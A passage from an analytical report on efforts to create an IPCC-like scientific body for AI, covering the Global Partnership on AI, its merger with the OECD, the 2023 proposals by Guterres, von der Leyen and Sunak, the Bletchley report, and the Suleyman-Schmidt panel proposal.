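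If the change was a concession, it achieved little. The United States stayed out for nine more months, and when Parker objected in January, the objections were about restrictions and duplication, with no mention of the climate. The French did not avoid the comparison with the IPCC either. In September 2019 Macron told the UN General Assembly that the world had the knowledge to meet its challenges, from the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart to "what we are building on technological revolutions" (the French Presidency's *Discours du président de la République*, translated). A month later, Ghallab named the IPCC as the inspiration.

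The name may also have changed because "partnership" described the body better. By the autumn, the plan included a council of ministers, industry members and two national research centres, and few people would call that a panel. Wyckoff's explanation for the name is perhaps slightly more likely than not, given where he worked, but he is the only source for it. It explains only the name, because a government that disliked the IPCC's subject could still have accepted its method under another title.

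### Fear of regulation, and who makes policy

The evidence for American fear of regulation is much stronger. Parker and Kratsios both stated it on the record, before and after the reversal, and the result reflects the point they insisted on. The purpose the Americans objected to was also real. Wyckoff says Canada and France saw the IPAI as a check on the "free-wheeling U.S. approach", which agrees with what Bertrand Pailhès, the coordinator of France's AI strategy, had told parliament about resisting commercial influence from North America.

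This explains less of the outcome than it seems to, because the OECD secretariat and the four working groups were public by November 2019, while the United States was still refusing to join. Canada and France may have designed them with the United States in mind. That is quite likely for the OECD's role, since Brookings reports that the United States supported the choice of host and suggested the OECD Principles as the foundation. It is much less convincing for the working groups, since no American official seems to have asked for a group on the future of work in place of one on the state of the science.

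Brookings reports that "some large European countries" were as adamant as the United States from the outset that government officials should make AI policy in places like the OECD and the European Commission. GPAI was to help put that policy into practice by providing technical tools. Wyckoff's account calls for some caution because he does not name the countries, and the OECD, his former employer, benefited from this arrangement. But it would help explain why no other member appears to have fought for a stronger body, which American pressure alone does not. The Commission was weeks away from publishing its own plans for AI, and European governments had little reason to want a second source of recommendations that they did not control.

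The same restriction appears in GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the members approved under a different American administration. The document focuses GPAI's work on applying AI and implementing the principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". If the Trump administration alone had wanted this limit, the other members could have tried to drop it after Trump left office.

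### The part that nobody objected to

Parker did not want a heavy-handed body, Kratsios did not want one that set standards or made policy, and the Europeans wanted policy left to officials. None of these objections was to scientific assessment, and a panel barred from recommending policies, as the IPCC is, would have met nearly all of them. It would not have answered Parker's complaint about duplication, but the OECD's observatory collected data on policies and trends rather than reviewing the research.

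Canada and France were badly placed to make that offer because their mandate promised both assessment and guidance in a few lines, without separating them. People interpreted it differently. According to Brookings, France gave the body "a long-term role in proposing guidelines" for AI at the 2019 summit. The same year, the OECD described it as a source of "long-term reflection from the scientific community", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). Macron wanted debate, while O wanted common rules. Akaishi's comment that the idea was not clear seems a fair summary of the position in November 2019.

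So when governments objected to the guidance, its supporters had no well-defined assessment function to fall back on. There were no procedures to defend, no promised first report, and no group of scientists who had already been told they would write one. Governments could still easily agree on projects, which each could like for its own reasons. The loose mandate probably did more damage to the scientific part of the plan than American hostility did, although the problem became visible only because of that hostility. A tighter mandate might also have kept some countries away, and in 2018 Canada and France had good reason to keep their options open.

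GPAI did keep some of the IPCC's wording. By November 2021, GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) described it as assessing, "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", the information relevant to understanding AI's impacts and "options for adaptation and mitigation". This is the IPCC's description of its role, with AI in place of climate change. Adaptation and mitigation are climate terms for living with a warmer world and cutting emissions, and they make little sense in a document about AI unless somebody copied them. The revised terms of reference kept the sentence a year later, two paragraphs above the one that rules out work on norms and policy.

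## Did the Global Partnership do the work of a scientific panel?

GPAI did not do the work of a scientific panel, although its rules eventually required something close. The terms of reference that it revised in November 2022 contained the sentence copied from the IPCC and also required GPAI's experts to write an annual report with "an overview of AI developments". The experts wrote annual reports, but these mostly described their own projects.

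### How GPAI ran

Governments made the final decisions through a council, which met once a year with ministers and three times a year with officials. A two-thirds majority could pass a proposal over a member's objection. Kohler and colleagues had wanted qualified majorities for a scientific panel, but GPAI's council decided on members, themes, projects and budgets rather than on scientific findings.

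A steering committee of six government representatives and six experts drew up a yearly work plan. The experts in the four working groups all served as individuals. Each member country could nominate up to three of them, and others applied on their own. Centres in Montreal and Paris, and later one in Tokyo, supported the experts. The secretariat at the OECD supported the governments, and its coordinating role did not extend to the substance of the experts' work.

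A working group proposed a project, the steering committee put it in the plan and the council's officials approved it. The experts then wrote the report. Governments could comment on the draft, but the project's leaders had the final say over the text. This gave GPAI's experts more freedom over wording than IPCC authors have, but less protection against error, because the rules required review only by other GPAI experts and provided for no outside review.

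GPAI did not lack expertise. By 2023 it had 150 experts. Its *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) gives their backgrounds as 56% science, 21% industry and 8% civil society, with the rest from international organisations, governments and trade unions. Industry had a larger share of the group on innovation and commercialisation, where GPAI (2025) counted 18 of 33 experts from companies. The responsible AI group included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI.

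GPAI had little expert time to draw on. It expected six to eight unpaid hours a month from each expert, which for 150 people equals the work of six or seven full-time staff. In 2023 the experts divided that time among 18 projects. The IPCC also relies on volunteers, but hundreds of them work on one set of reports.

### What it published

Some of the projects were good ideas. In one, experts designed a way for social media companies to test whether their recommender systems, the software that picks what a user sees next, push people towards terrorist and violent extremist content. The companies would publish the results without exposing personal data or trade secrets. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, written for the 2022 summit in Tokyo, the experts also pushed successfully for pilot projects in international forums. This was a serious attempt to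 get evidence from companies, but it only proposed studies that still had to be done.

Another project produced a roadmap on AI and climate change in 2021, and its experts later wrote a report with the OECD on the environmental impact of computing for AI. A third dealt with data trusts, in which trustees look after data on behalf of the people it concerns. The experts reviewed current methods of designing such trusts, then explored how the trusts might help with cycling in London, small farms in India and climate migration in Peru.

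The data trusts review came closest to a scientific assessment because it gathered existing knowledge about a question, but it covered one narrow topic. The list of projects would have been little help to a minister who wanted to know how fast AI was improving or which of its supposed harms had good evidence.

The layout of the 2022 report shows what GPAI cared about. For each project, GPAI set out what the experts had achieved, whether the work was practical and scalable, and which of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals it served. The report lists the drug discovery project, for example, as contributing to goals 3 and 9. It has no heading for how strong the evidence was or where researchers disagreed.

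Joanna Shields, who chaired the expert group, called that report a "starting point" for what she expected to be a "seminal publication". The 2023 edition was the first under the revised terms, so it should have contained the overview of AI developments. Instead, GPAI filled it with projects, a workshop and plans for an AI academy. Its short passage on the year's main development contains a small error that outside reviewers would have caught: it refers to the product as "ChatGPT-3", confusing the chatbot ChatGPT with GPT-3, a model from 2020.

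### A request for "a quick analysis"

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, GPAI's American members asked the experts for something very like an assessment: "a quick analysis" of how generative AI (systems that produce text or images) would add to the problems AI already posed. Inma Martinez, who had succeeded Shields, gathered the working groups' co-chairs in January 2023 and proposed a town hall. It took place on 15 May, five and a half months after ChatGPT came out. Governments asked how to define generative AI, which of its risks existing rules did not cover and how to measure its performance. The experts gave presentations, took questions and offered to answer further questions briefly afterwards.

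A few days later the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, called on GPAI to carry out practical projects on the subject. In September, 80 experts and officials met for a two-day workshop in Montreal and proposed 44 initiatives. The organisers had planned a session on climate change, one of GPAI's four priorities, but cancelled it because too few people were interested. The experts also proposed a project on the safety of generative AI, but the council had still not approved it in November, a year after ChatGPT's release.

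The United States' request was consistent with its objection in 2020, which had been to policymaking, not to evidence. GPAI could not answer it well because it had no review of the research to update and no team whose job was to write one. Instead, it used its procedure for starting projects.

### Three failings

Andrew Wyckoff's article for Brookings blames GPAI's troubles on its organisation, its money and its mission.

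Canada and France controlled the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) through the centres in Montreal and Paris, which oversaw the working groups and so ran all the substantive work. Other members had no clear way to contribute through their own institutions, and they came to feel that GPAI belonged to its founders. The 2022 terms allowed members to support projects through national AI institutes, but only with the council's approval, and by then GPAI was more than two years old.

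This structure also made it hard to raise money. Governments can easily pay an international organisation, but Wyckoff says it is nearly impossible for them to give money to another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The uncertain funding caused frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff estimates that any new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

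GPAI's funding may not have been far below the yearly figure. By June 2024, each member's contribution to the secretariat was €54,000, according to GPAI's concept note on its future (2024). If all 29 members paid in full, that made about €1.6 million a year. Canada and Quebec had promised the Montreal centre C$15 million, or C$3 million a year if both shares ran for five years. Together this comes to roughly US$4 million a year, not counting France's spending on the Paris centre. So the amount was probably a smaller problem than the lack of guaranteed funding. The secretariat depended on voluntary contributions, and only Canada and France provided the basic project money.

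Brookings considers the third failing, the mission, the most fundamental. Many experts joined believing they would recommend policy and take part in international policymaking, but governments wanted only practical tools from them. The experts became frustrated, and the partnership produced few useful results.

The experts' own reports support this account. In 2022 Shields wrote that GPAI had a role to "set the standards" for using AI, although Kratsios had announced two years earlier that it would not set standards. The experts made twelve recommendations to governments, including one to consider either a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry. That same autumn, the governments' revised terms ruled out policy work. Shields asked the governments to trust the experts and "listen to them", but the report's main request was the more modest one that each government pick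 a project and adopt it.

The experts wanted influence over policy, and the governments wanted tools. Neither was asking for a regular scientific assessment, and a body that only reported on the state of the research would have disappointed both.

Wyckoff's judgement of the results may be a little harsh, since GPAI reported delivering 18 projects in 2023 alone. He contrasts GPAI with the OECD, his former employer, which in the same years produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking incidents, all of which governments could use directly.

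GPAI also attracted new members, growing from 15 at its launch to 29 by 2024, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the newcomers. Brookings calls this growth GPAI's clearest success, and GPAI achieved it while many governments were losing interest in international cooperation. More members could have given a scientific panel more data and a wider choice of authors, but for GPAI they mainly meant more governments with a say over the projects.

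### The merger with the OECD

GPAI stopped being a separate body after the agreement on hosting its secretariat ran out. That agreement, between Canada, France and the OECD, was due to end in December 2023, and talks that year on a new one failed. Members extended it to 30 June 2024 and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting solution. The group said GPAI could either keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's work on AI and keep its name. The council's officials chose the merger in March 2024 and approved the final concept note on 26 June.

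Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi the following week. In the same city in 2023, they had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", and they repeated that promise in the merger declaration (GPAI, 2024). The new body started with 44 countries (OECD, 2024) because it took in every member of either organisation.

The concept note changed who controlled the work:

| | GPAI under the 2022 terms | GPAI after the merger |
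| --- | --- | --- |
| How governments decide | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Who drafts reports | Expert working groups | The secretariat at the OECD, in consultation with experts |
| Who approves them | The experts leading the project | A plenary of member governments |
| How experts join | Nomination by a member, or their own application | Nomination by a member, or an invitation from the secretariat |
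| What members pay | Equal shares, €54,000 by 2024 | €20,000 a year for those outside the OECD's core budget |

Governments now approve the text, as they do in the IPCC, but the secretariat drafts it and the experts only advise. Experts can publish their own work under a separate "affiliated" brand after members have had three weeks to comment. The partnership's budget does not pay for this work.

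The merger dealt with most of the administrative problems. OECD members pay through their regular dues, a single secretariat serves governments and experts, and reports can go directly to policymakers. All members have equal standing, whether or not they belong to the OECD.

By 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries and the European Union, with more than 500 experts, according to OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. China is not a member, and Senegal is the only African member. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the latest to join, in February 2026. Saudi Arabia would probably not have been able to sign the 2019 draft declaration, because it included a commitment to a free press.

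At their meeting that month, ministers listed GPAI's main projects, including a database of national policies, a toolkit for governments, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a framework through which companies voluntarily report how they manage risks (GPAI, 2026). They also listed analysis of new developments such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and live data on the world's computing capacity for AI, which Kohler and colleagues had found missing in 2019. These are useful sources for a scientific assessment, and the company reports could supply evidence that is otherwise hard to get. But the list does not include a regular review of what the research as a whole shows.

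### Dilution or bad administration?

With better administration, including steady funding and a proper role for other members, GPAI could have kept its staff, finished more projects and perhaps stayed independent. But it still would not have produced an assessment unless someone had taken on the job of writing one.

The governments' decision to replace assessment with projects is also only a partial explanation. The 2022 terms allowed working groups to "consolidate and assess existing information", and the annual report was an obvious place to do so for AI as a whole. But the money, the approvals and most of the experts' limited time went to projects. The committee responsible for leading the annual report included the working groups' co-chairs, who already had those projects to oversee. An ambitious chair might still have managed a short review of the science, though probably not a thorough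 one every year.

The merger is a rough test of the two explanations. It removed much of the administrative trouble, but two years later GPAI still had no regular assessment among its main projects. This suggests that GPAI lacked one mainly because its task had changed, and that administrative problems explain much of its difficulty with the task it was given. The test is imperfect because governments had already commissioned the International AI Safety Report by the time of the merger, so they had less reason to ask GPAI for another report.

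American membership did not cause the Global Partnership's administrative faults. Canada and France had planned the two centres before the United States joined, and an IPAI run by the same two governments would probably have had the same trouble with money and with members who felt left out.

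## What did political leaders ask for in 2023, and what did they get?

In 2023, political leaders returned to the idea of an IPCC for AI, while GPAI's experts were still proposing projects on generative AI. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release. In May, hundreds of AI developers, academics and other experts signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in speeches that called for a panel.

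Some of the statement's signatories were building the technology, but other experts, as Sunak acknowledged, thought the danger would never arise, and ministers could not easily judge who was right. In 2018 Canada and France had wanted a panel to guide the adoption of AI. Leaders in 2023 wanted to know how dangerous AI was, a question much better suited to scientific assessment.

### Guterres and a new UN body

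António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first, on 12 June, when he presented a policy brief that was mostly about lies and hatred online. In his *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he urged the world to take developers' warnings about AI seriously. He also said he would look favourably on a new UN agency for AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he suggested modelling it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has both expertise and some regulatory powers.

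Guterres widened the list of models on 18 July, when Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the IPCC. The IAEA monitors nuclear material, ICAO checks national rules against international standards, and the IPCC reports on research. Guterres wanted the new entity to gather expertise for governments that lacked it, support joint research on AI tools, and "establish and administer" whatever monitoring and governance countries agreed on.

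Like the Franco-Canadian plan, Guterres's proposal put scientific advice and governance in one body, so a government that feared UN regulation of AI would have had to oppose the scientific part too. He had a reason to go beyond science, because a report alone does nothing about the two problems he raised. He said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world almost without trace, and that private companies lead the field to an unusual degree.

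The UN Secretary-General set up the UN advisory body to examine options for the entity rather than drafting a design. By November, one of the body's three subjects was how to build scientific consensus on risks and challenges.

### Von der Leyen's panel

At the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September, von der Leyen called for a global framework for AI risks, developed by Europe and its partners, and for a body similar to the IPCC (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023). The body would consult scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators on the risks and potential benefits of AI. She said the framework would "eventually" need to reach the wider UN, so she seems to have expected it to start with a smaller group of countries.

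Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023) misdescribed her proposal as an "oversight body" similar to the IPCC, which has no oversight role.

Von der Leyen was clearer three days later in her annual speech to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023). She described the IPCC as a global panel that gives policymakers the latest science, and asked for a similar one on the risks and benefits of AI, with "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". She dealt with regulation separately, through the EU's AI Act, then still in the legislative process. Her panel could therefore have limited itself to science, unlike Guterres's entity.

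Including companies would have been useful because they held much of the evidence, but they would also have helped to judge the dangers of their own products. Kohler and colleagues' 2019 proposal let companies submit material but not vote on the report. Von der Leyen did not say whether companies would write the text, comment on it or only answer questions.

She had moved on from the idea by 2 November, when she spoke at Sunak's summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), the prepared text, she recalled that she had "thought about something like the IPCC" but said the debate since then had made it clearer what was needed. She now wanted four things:

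- independent scientists with public money and supercomputers to evaluate AI systems
- internationally accepted procedures for testing safety
- routine reporting and follow-up of serious incidents
- a system of alerts from trusted sources

All of these would produce evidence or warnings, and governments had too little of both. But none of them involves weighing the evidence as a whole, which was the point of a panel. Her new emphasis on scientists who were "free to call out those risks" also fits poorly with a forum that includes the companies.

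### Sunak's panel

Sunak made his proposal in London on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and that any such understanding would have to keep up with the technology. He proposed a "truly global expert panel", inspired by the IPCC and nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science report".

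The proposal suited a government that did not want to legislate yet. Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. He did not rely on the report alone, and also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, building on a taskforce with £100 million of public money. A sceptic could still see the report as a way to put off regulation.

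Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and others put forward a panel of their own the same month. The table compares only the political leaders' calls.

| | Guterres, June to November | Von der Leyen, September | Sunak, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | All of AI, including its governance and use for development | Risks and benefits | The state of AI science, mainly to understand risks |
| Members | Open to the whole UN, with a role for companies, scientists and civil society | Scientists, technology companies and independent experts | Experts nominated by the countries and organisations at one summit |
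| Permanence | A new UN entity | Apparently a standing body, like the IPCC | A panel, with one report promised |
| Main task | Pooling expertise, monitoring and governance | Giving policymakers the latest science | Writing the report |

None of the three explained who would approve the text or pay for the work. The comparison with the IPCC made their proposals sound more alike and more complete than they were.

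### What the summit agreed

On 2 November, Sunak told the summit that "the whole international community" had agreed to his panel (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The Chair's statement of the same day, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), describes a more modest agreement, in which 29 countries and the European Union agreed to "support the development" of a report. Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. A group of leading AI academics would support him, and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries would advise.

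Sunak had proposed that a panel of nominated experts publish the report. The statement instead made the nominees advisers to a chair whom Britain had chosen. Procedures later published by the UK government give the chair ultimate responsibility for the report and the final decision.

The plan also no longer let organisations nominate experts. Read literally, Sunak's speech would have allowed the AI companies and civil society groups at the summit to do so, but the statement mentions only countries. The government asked those countries not to nominate people with large commercial interests, which ruled out the sort of role that von der Leyen had offered companies in September.

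The scope also narrowed. Sunak had spoken of the state of AI science, but the statement covers only the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It calls this scope "narrowly defined" and leaves out the benefits, which von der Leyen had wanted to include, and the gap between rich and poor countries, which Guterres considered urgent.

The countries agreed to one report, due before the next summit, in South Korea. Sunak called it the "inaugural report", which implies that more would follow. The statement also refers to sustaining a shared understanding as capabilities increase, but it does not provide for a second report, a budget or a permanent secretariat. Like the Franco-Canadian mandate of 2018, the statement does not mention the IPCC.

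Several commentators nevertheless mistook the result for something closer to an IPCC. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, listed an international advisory panel modelled on the IPCC among the summit's achievements. In December, Emerald's *UK AI Summit will promote some global cooperation* (2023) credited the summit with a "recurrent scientific process", although governments had so far agreed to only one report.

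The statement still kept the core of a scientific assessment, a report that would summarise existing research, identify priorities for further work and make no policy recommendations. That would have answered Kratsios's main objection in 2020. The report also had a named chair and a deadline, neither of which the Franco-Canadian plan ever had for an assessment.

### Why Britain chose a report

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the decision to MPs on 8 November, appearing with Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

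Speed was the main reason. Clifford expected companies to release new models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Nobody could predict what they would be able to do. He wanted a summary of the science ready just before they came out, which left about six months. Britain supported the UN's work but did not want to depend on it for the next summit, because "these things traditionally take a long time". Britain chose Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and would commit to the deadline.

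Clifford also wanted the nominees to come from outside government, and expected most of them to be academics. He said this would let all the countries take part "in an equal way". He did not explain why, but presumably most of these governments had few AI specialists, while nearly all could find a suitable professor. This equality applied only to the advisers, since Britain had picked the chair and would run the secretariat. Mian told the MPs that officials had come to know Bengio through the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce.

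Another aim was to bring in China. Clifford described two meetings on the second day of the summit. Sunak led one for "like-minded" countries and AI companies, on government testing of new models. The technology secretary chaired the other, where ministers from all the countries discussed the report. The Associated Press reported in Quartz that China did not attend the second day, but Clifford said it took part in the ministers' meeting and signed up to the report. Testing involved security cooperation that Britain did not have with China. A review of existing research required much less trust, so both China and the United States could support it.

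Clifford told the committee that the report was inspired by the IPCC but that "there are obviously ways in which it does not fit". His account of who would write it was slightly confusing. When Aaron Bell, an MP, asked about the writing group, Clifford replied that it was effectively a small secretariat, which would type the text, while the countries' panel would provide the scientific expertise. The Chair's statement, six days earlier, had given Bengio a separate group of academics for this. The difference matters because a report written by national nominees would have been closer to what Sunak had proposed.

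### Retreat or faster route?

The argument that the Bletchley agreement was a retreat starts with governments' limited role in the report. IPCC members negotiate the summary, whereas at Bletchley governments agreed only that Bengio would write a report and that they would name advisers. A minister could do both and then ignore the report without having accepted any of its findings. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the countries as having "welcomed the UK's initiative". The word "initiative" is accurate, because no other country would have had a duty to continue the work if a later British government had lost interest.

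Clifford's argument for speed also supports a permanent body, because if each generation of models can make a summary out of date, governments need a new one regularly. When Bell asked whether the report would go out of date immediately, Clifford answered that the next summit was only six months away. But he also said that future hosts would decide whether their summits remained about safety. By early 2025 France was hosting an "AI Action Summit", so a report that depended on the summits could easily have been dropped from the agenda.

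The statement lists only three countries from sub-Saharan Africa at Bletchley: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In his speech, *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Guterres stressed that "one country or group of countries cannot dominate" the UN's new advisory body. He said the British report could help to inform that body's work. However, the report was due months too late to inform the preliminary recommendations, which the advisory body planned to deliver by the end of 2023.

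Defenders of the British approach can reply that there was no permanent body to retreat from. Sunak proposed his panel only a week before the summit, and his speech promised one report. Clifford said that in the summer his team would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda, and he counted the report among the best outcomes they had hoped for. Gill, writing from outside government, judged the summit's outcomes as a whole in much the same way, though he thought its focus was limited.

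The Chair's Summary lists more ambitious ideas that participants wanted to discuss at later summits, such as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law and making developers prove that a model is safe before release. The list does not include a permanent scientific panel. Britain wrote the list and may have left things out, but there is little sign that any government at Bletchley pressed for a panel. Von der Leyen, the leader most likely to do so, had just explained why she now wanted something else. Clifford told MPs that von der Leyen had welcomed the report as in line with her earlier call, although her prepared speech does not mention it.

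There was also a case for doing the science first and deciding on the institution afterwards, because a published report could give negotiators a working example of an assessment. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published a week before the summit, argued that any system for governing AI must trade off inclusiveness against speed. It suggested that Britain's new AI Safety Institute might eventually act as a precursor to an IPCC-like body.

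The best evidence for the faster route is that Bengio's team published an interim report on 17 May 2024, six and a half months after Bletchley. Canada and France had taken two years to get from a study group to the launch of GPAI. A permanent panel agreed at Bletchley would first have needed rules, money and members, and it is hard to see how 29 countries, including China and the United States, could have settled all that and published anything by May.

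The interim report also set out where experts disagreed, as an assessment should. According to the summary in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, they disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and about the risk of humanity losing control of AI. The report also stated that every current method of reducing the risks had limitations. A minister who had read the extinction statement a year earlier could now at least see that experts disputed its central concern.

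The report's scope was broader than the Chair's statement had suggested. It covered biased decisions, job losses and inequalities of economic power as well as misuse and loss of control, and noted that AI could improve wellbeing and speed up scientific discovery. Clifford had told MPs that bias counted as a safety risk, but acknowledged that governments disagreed about what "safety" should cover.

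The British plan offered a faster route to an assessment but retreated from creating an intergovernmental institution. Speed mattered more in November 2023, because governments lacked a reliable summary and had not agreed on the design of a body to write one. Losing government approval of the report also mattered somewhat less than the comparison with the IPCC suggests, since governments have approved a climate report and then refused to welcome it. The more serious loss was permanence, because the arrangement depended on one government continuing to pay for the secretariat and on the summits that followed.

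The report's first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in 2026. When the first came out, the UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home for the report.

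## What was the International Panel on AI Safety meant to be?

On 19 October 2023, a week before Sunak proposed his panel, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed one that scientists would run without diplomats. In a Financial Times article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, they called it the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) and described it as "an IPCC for AI". Eight days later, they and five others set out its principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), a short summary on the website of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

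Two of the seven authors ran companies that built large AI models. Suleyman was chief executive of Inflection AI, which he co-founded after leaving Google, and Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was by then an investor and philanthropist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment and Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*. Ian Bremmer ran Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and had just joined the United Nations' advisory body. Philip Zelikow, the historian who directed the 9/11 Commission, had become a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution on 16 October. All seven worked for American organisations or had made their careers in them, so they would have had to build international support from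 scratch.

### A scientific panel without diplomats

The idea began as part of a much larger proposal. In *The AI Power Paradox*, published in Foreign Affairs in August, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) called for at least three institutions. A scientific body would establish the facts. Another arrangement would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, with monitoring borrowed from arms control. A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to crises and could have extremely dangerous models taken offline. By October Suleyman was promoting the scientific body on its own, which a government that disliked the rest could accept more easily.

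Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to establish which models existed, what they could do, who was deploying them and where, and what models might be able to do in three years. These concrete questions would have been far more useful to a minister than the six broad perspectives in the Franco-Canadian mandate. But the panel could have answered only some of them from published papers, so it would have had to keep something like a register of models alongside its reviews of research.

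Suleyman and Schmidt's comparison with the IPCC was only partly accurate. They correctly wrote that the IPCC does no fundamental research, and said that the IPAIS would work in the same way, with computer scientists and researchers in charge instead of political appointees or diplomats. That leaves out the government delegates who approve IPCC summaries. Without them, the IPAIS could have published faster, but no government would have had to agree to what it published. In August, Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted the body to have "a global imprimatur" like the IPCC's, which comes largely from those governments.

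### The seven principles in operation

The Carnegie summary gives each principle a sentence or two. Putting them into practice would have taken rather more.

1. Global engagement. The panel would include experts from around the world so that "responsible governments" and companies trusted its work. It would have needed money to bring in people from countries with few AI specialists. Somebody would also have had to decide whether China's government counted as responsible.
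2. Science-led and expert-driven. Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society would produce analysis free of opinion and commercial bias. With company employees among them, the panel would have needed rules on declaring interests and on who could work on which chapter. The summary has none. "Free of opinion" is also a strange standard for forecasts, which depend on expert opinion.
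3. Focused. The panel would cover safety and security and leave other subjects to other bodies. A narrow scope is easier to staff and quicker to review. But the panel would have had to decide whether, for example, biased decisions were a safety problem, a question on which governments disagreed.
4. Impartial. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property, so that all the major players felt comfortable sharing detailed information. This would have required confidentiality agreements, secure storage and probably a check of each draft for trade secrets.
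5. Minimizing entanglement with politics. The panel would have no power to regulate or make policy. It could have told governments how well a safety measure worked, but not required anyone to use it. Presumably governments would not have approved the text either, though the summary does not mention approval.
6. Internationally recognized benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. The panel would have had to choose good tests, persuade companies in several countries to use them and find harder ones when models had mastered the old ones.
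7. Independent. Stable funding would protect the panel's analysis. In practice this means money promised for several years by sponsors who cannot withdraw it over an unwelcome finding.

### What companies would get for talking

The proposal's central bargain was that companies would share information in return for the panel's impartiality. Suleyman and colleagues defined "impartial" by what companies would need before they shared information, rather than in the usual sense of treating everyone alike.

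The IPAIS could not have given orders and would have kept trade secrets confidential, so a company might have told it things that it would tell nobody else. A company that tells a regulator about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model risks an order not to release it, and telling the public would also inform its competitors. Suleyman and Schmidt called the IPAIS "a trusted body to report into" and hoped that it would create common expectations about sharing even before any law did. Those expectations could have encouraged disclosure, because a company loses less by disclosing something when its rivals disclose it too.

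However, the panel's reports would have gone to governments, which can regulate. Suppose three developers had told the panel in confidence that their new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The panel could have published the finding without naming them, and a parliament could have responded with a law that bound all three. Company lawyers would have foreseen this. They would also have noticed that the summary says the panel would "initially" be purely fact-finding, but doesn't explain what it might become.

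The secrecy would also have made the panel's reports harder to check. Anyone who doubts a sentence in an IPCC report can look up the papers behind it and read the reviewers' comments. Readers could not have done this for a sentence based on a company's confidential test results, and a government that disliked the finding could have objected that it couldn't be checked.

The proposal also did not explain why a company with something to hide would take part. Bremmer and Suleyman, who co-wrote it, were more sceptical about voluntary action elsewhere. In August they had written that authorities needed an audit system with direct access to the core technology, and in December they wrote in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) that the businesses and technologists who would control AI "have little incentive to self-regulate". Reporting to a panel is a smaller step than self-regulation, but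 it depends on much the same goodwill from companies.

If companies refused full access, Suleyman and Schmidt proposed that the panel instead gather all the public information in one reliable place. That would have been valuable in 2023. It would also have been an ordinary scientific assessment, which the panel could have done without promising companies anything.

### Three tensions in the design

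The article and the summary differ somewhat on research. In the article, the panel stays out of primary research to avoid conflicts of interest, but in the summary it helps to produce metrics where agreed ones do not exist. Designing a good test of, say, whether a model can deceive its users is difficult research. The summary also describes a network of safety institutes that would do research directly, which might resolve this. The panel could have identified a missing test, left an institute to build it and then assessed the results, though it would still have had some stake in a test it had requested.

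In both texts, the panel would also keep "tabs on both technical and policy solutions", although it was meant to stay out of policy. These aims are largely compatible, since the IPCC reviews policies for cutting emissions without recommending any. But such a review takes economists and lawyers, and Suleyman and Schmidt had emphasised computer scientists. According to the summary, the panel's work was also expected to build consensus on the most important risks to reduce. Comparing a likely but modest harm with an unlikely catastrophe is partly a matter of values, so technical expertise alone cannot settle it.

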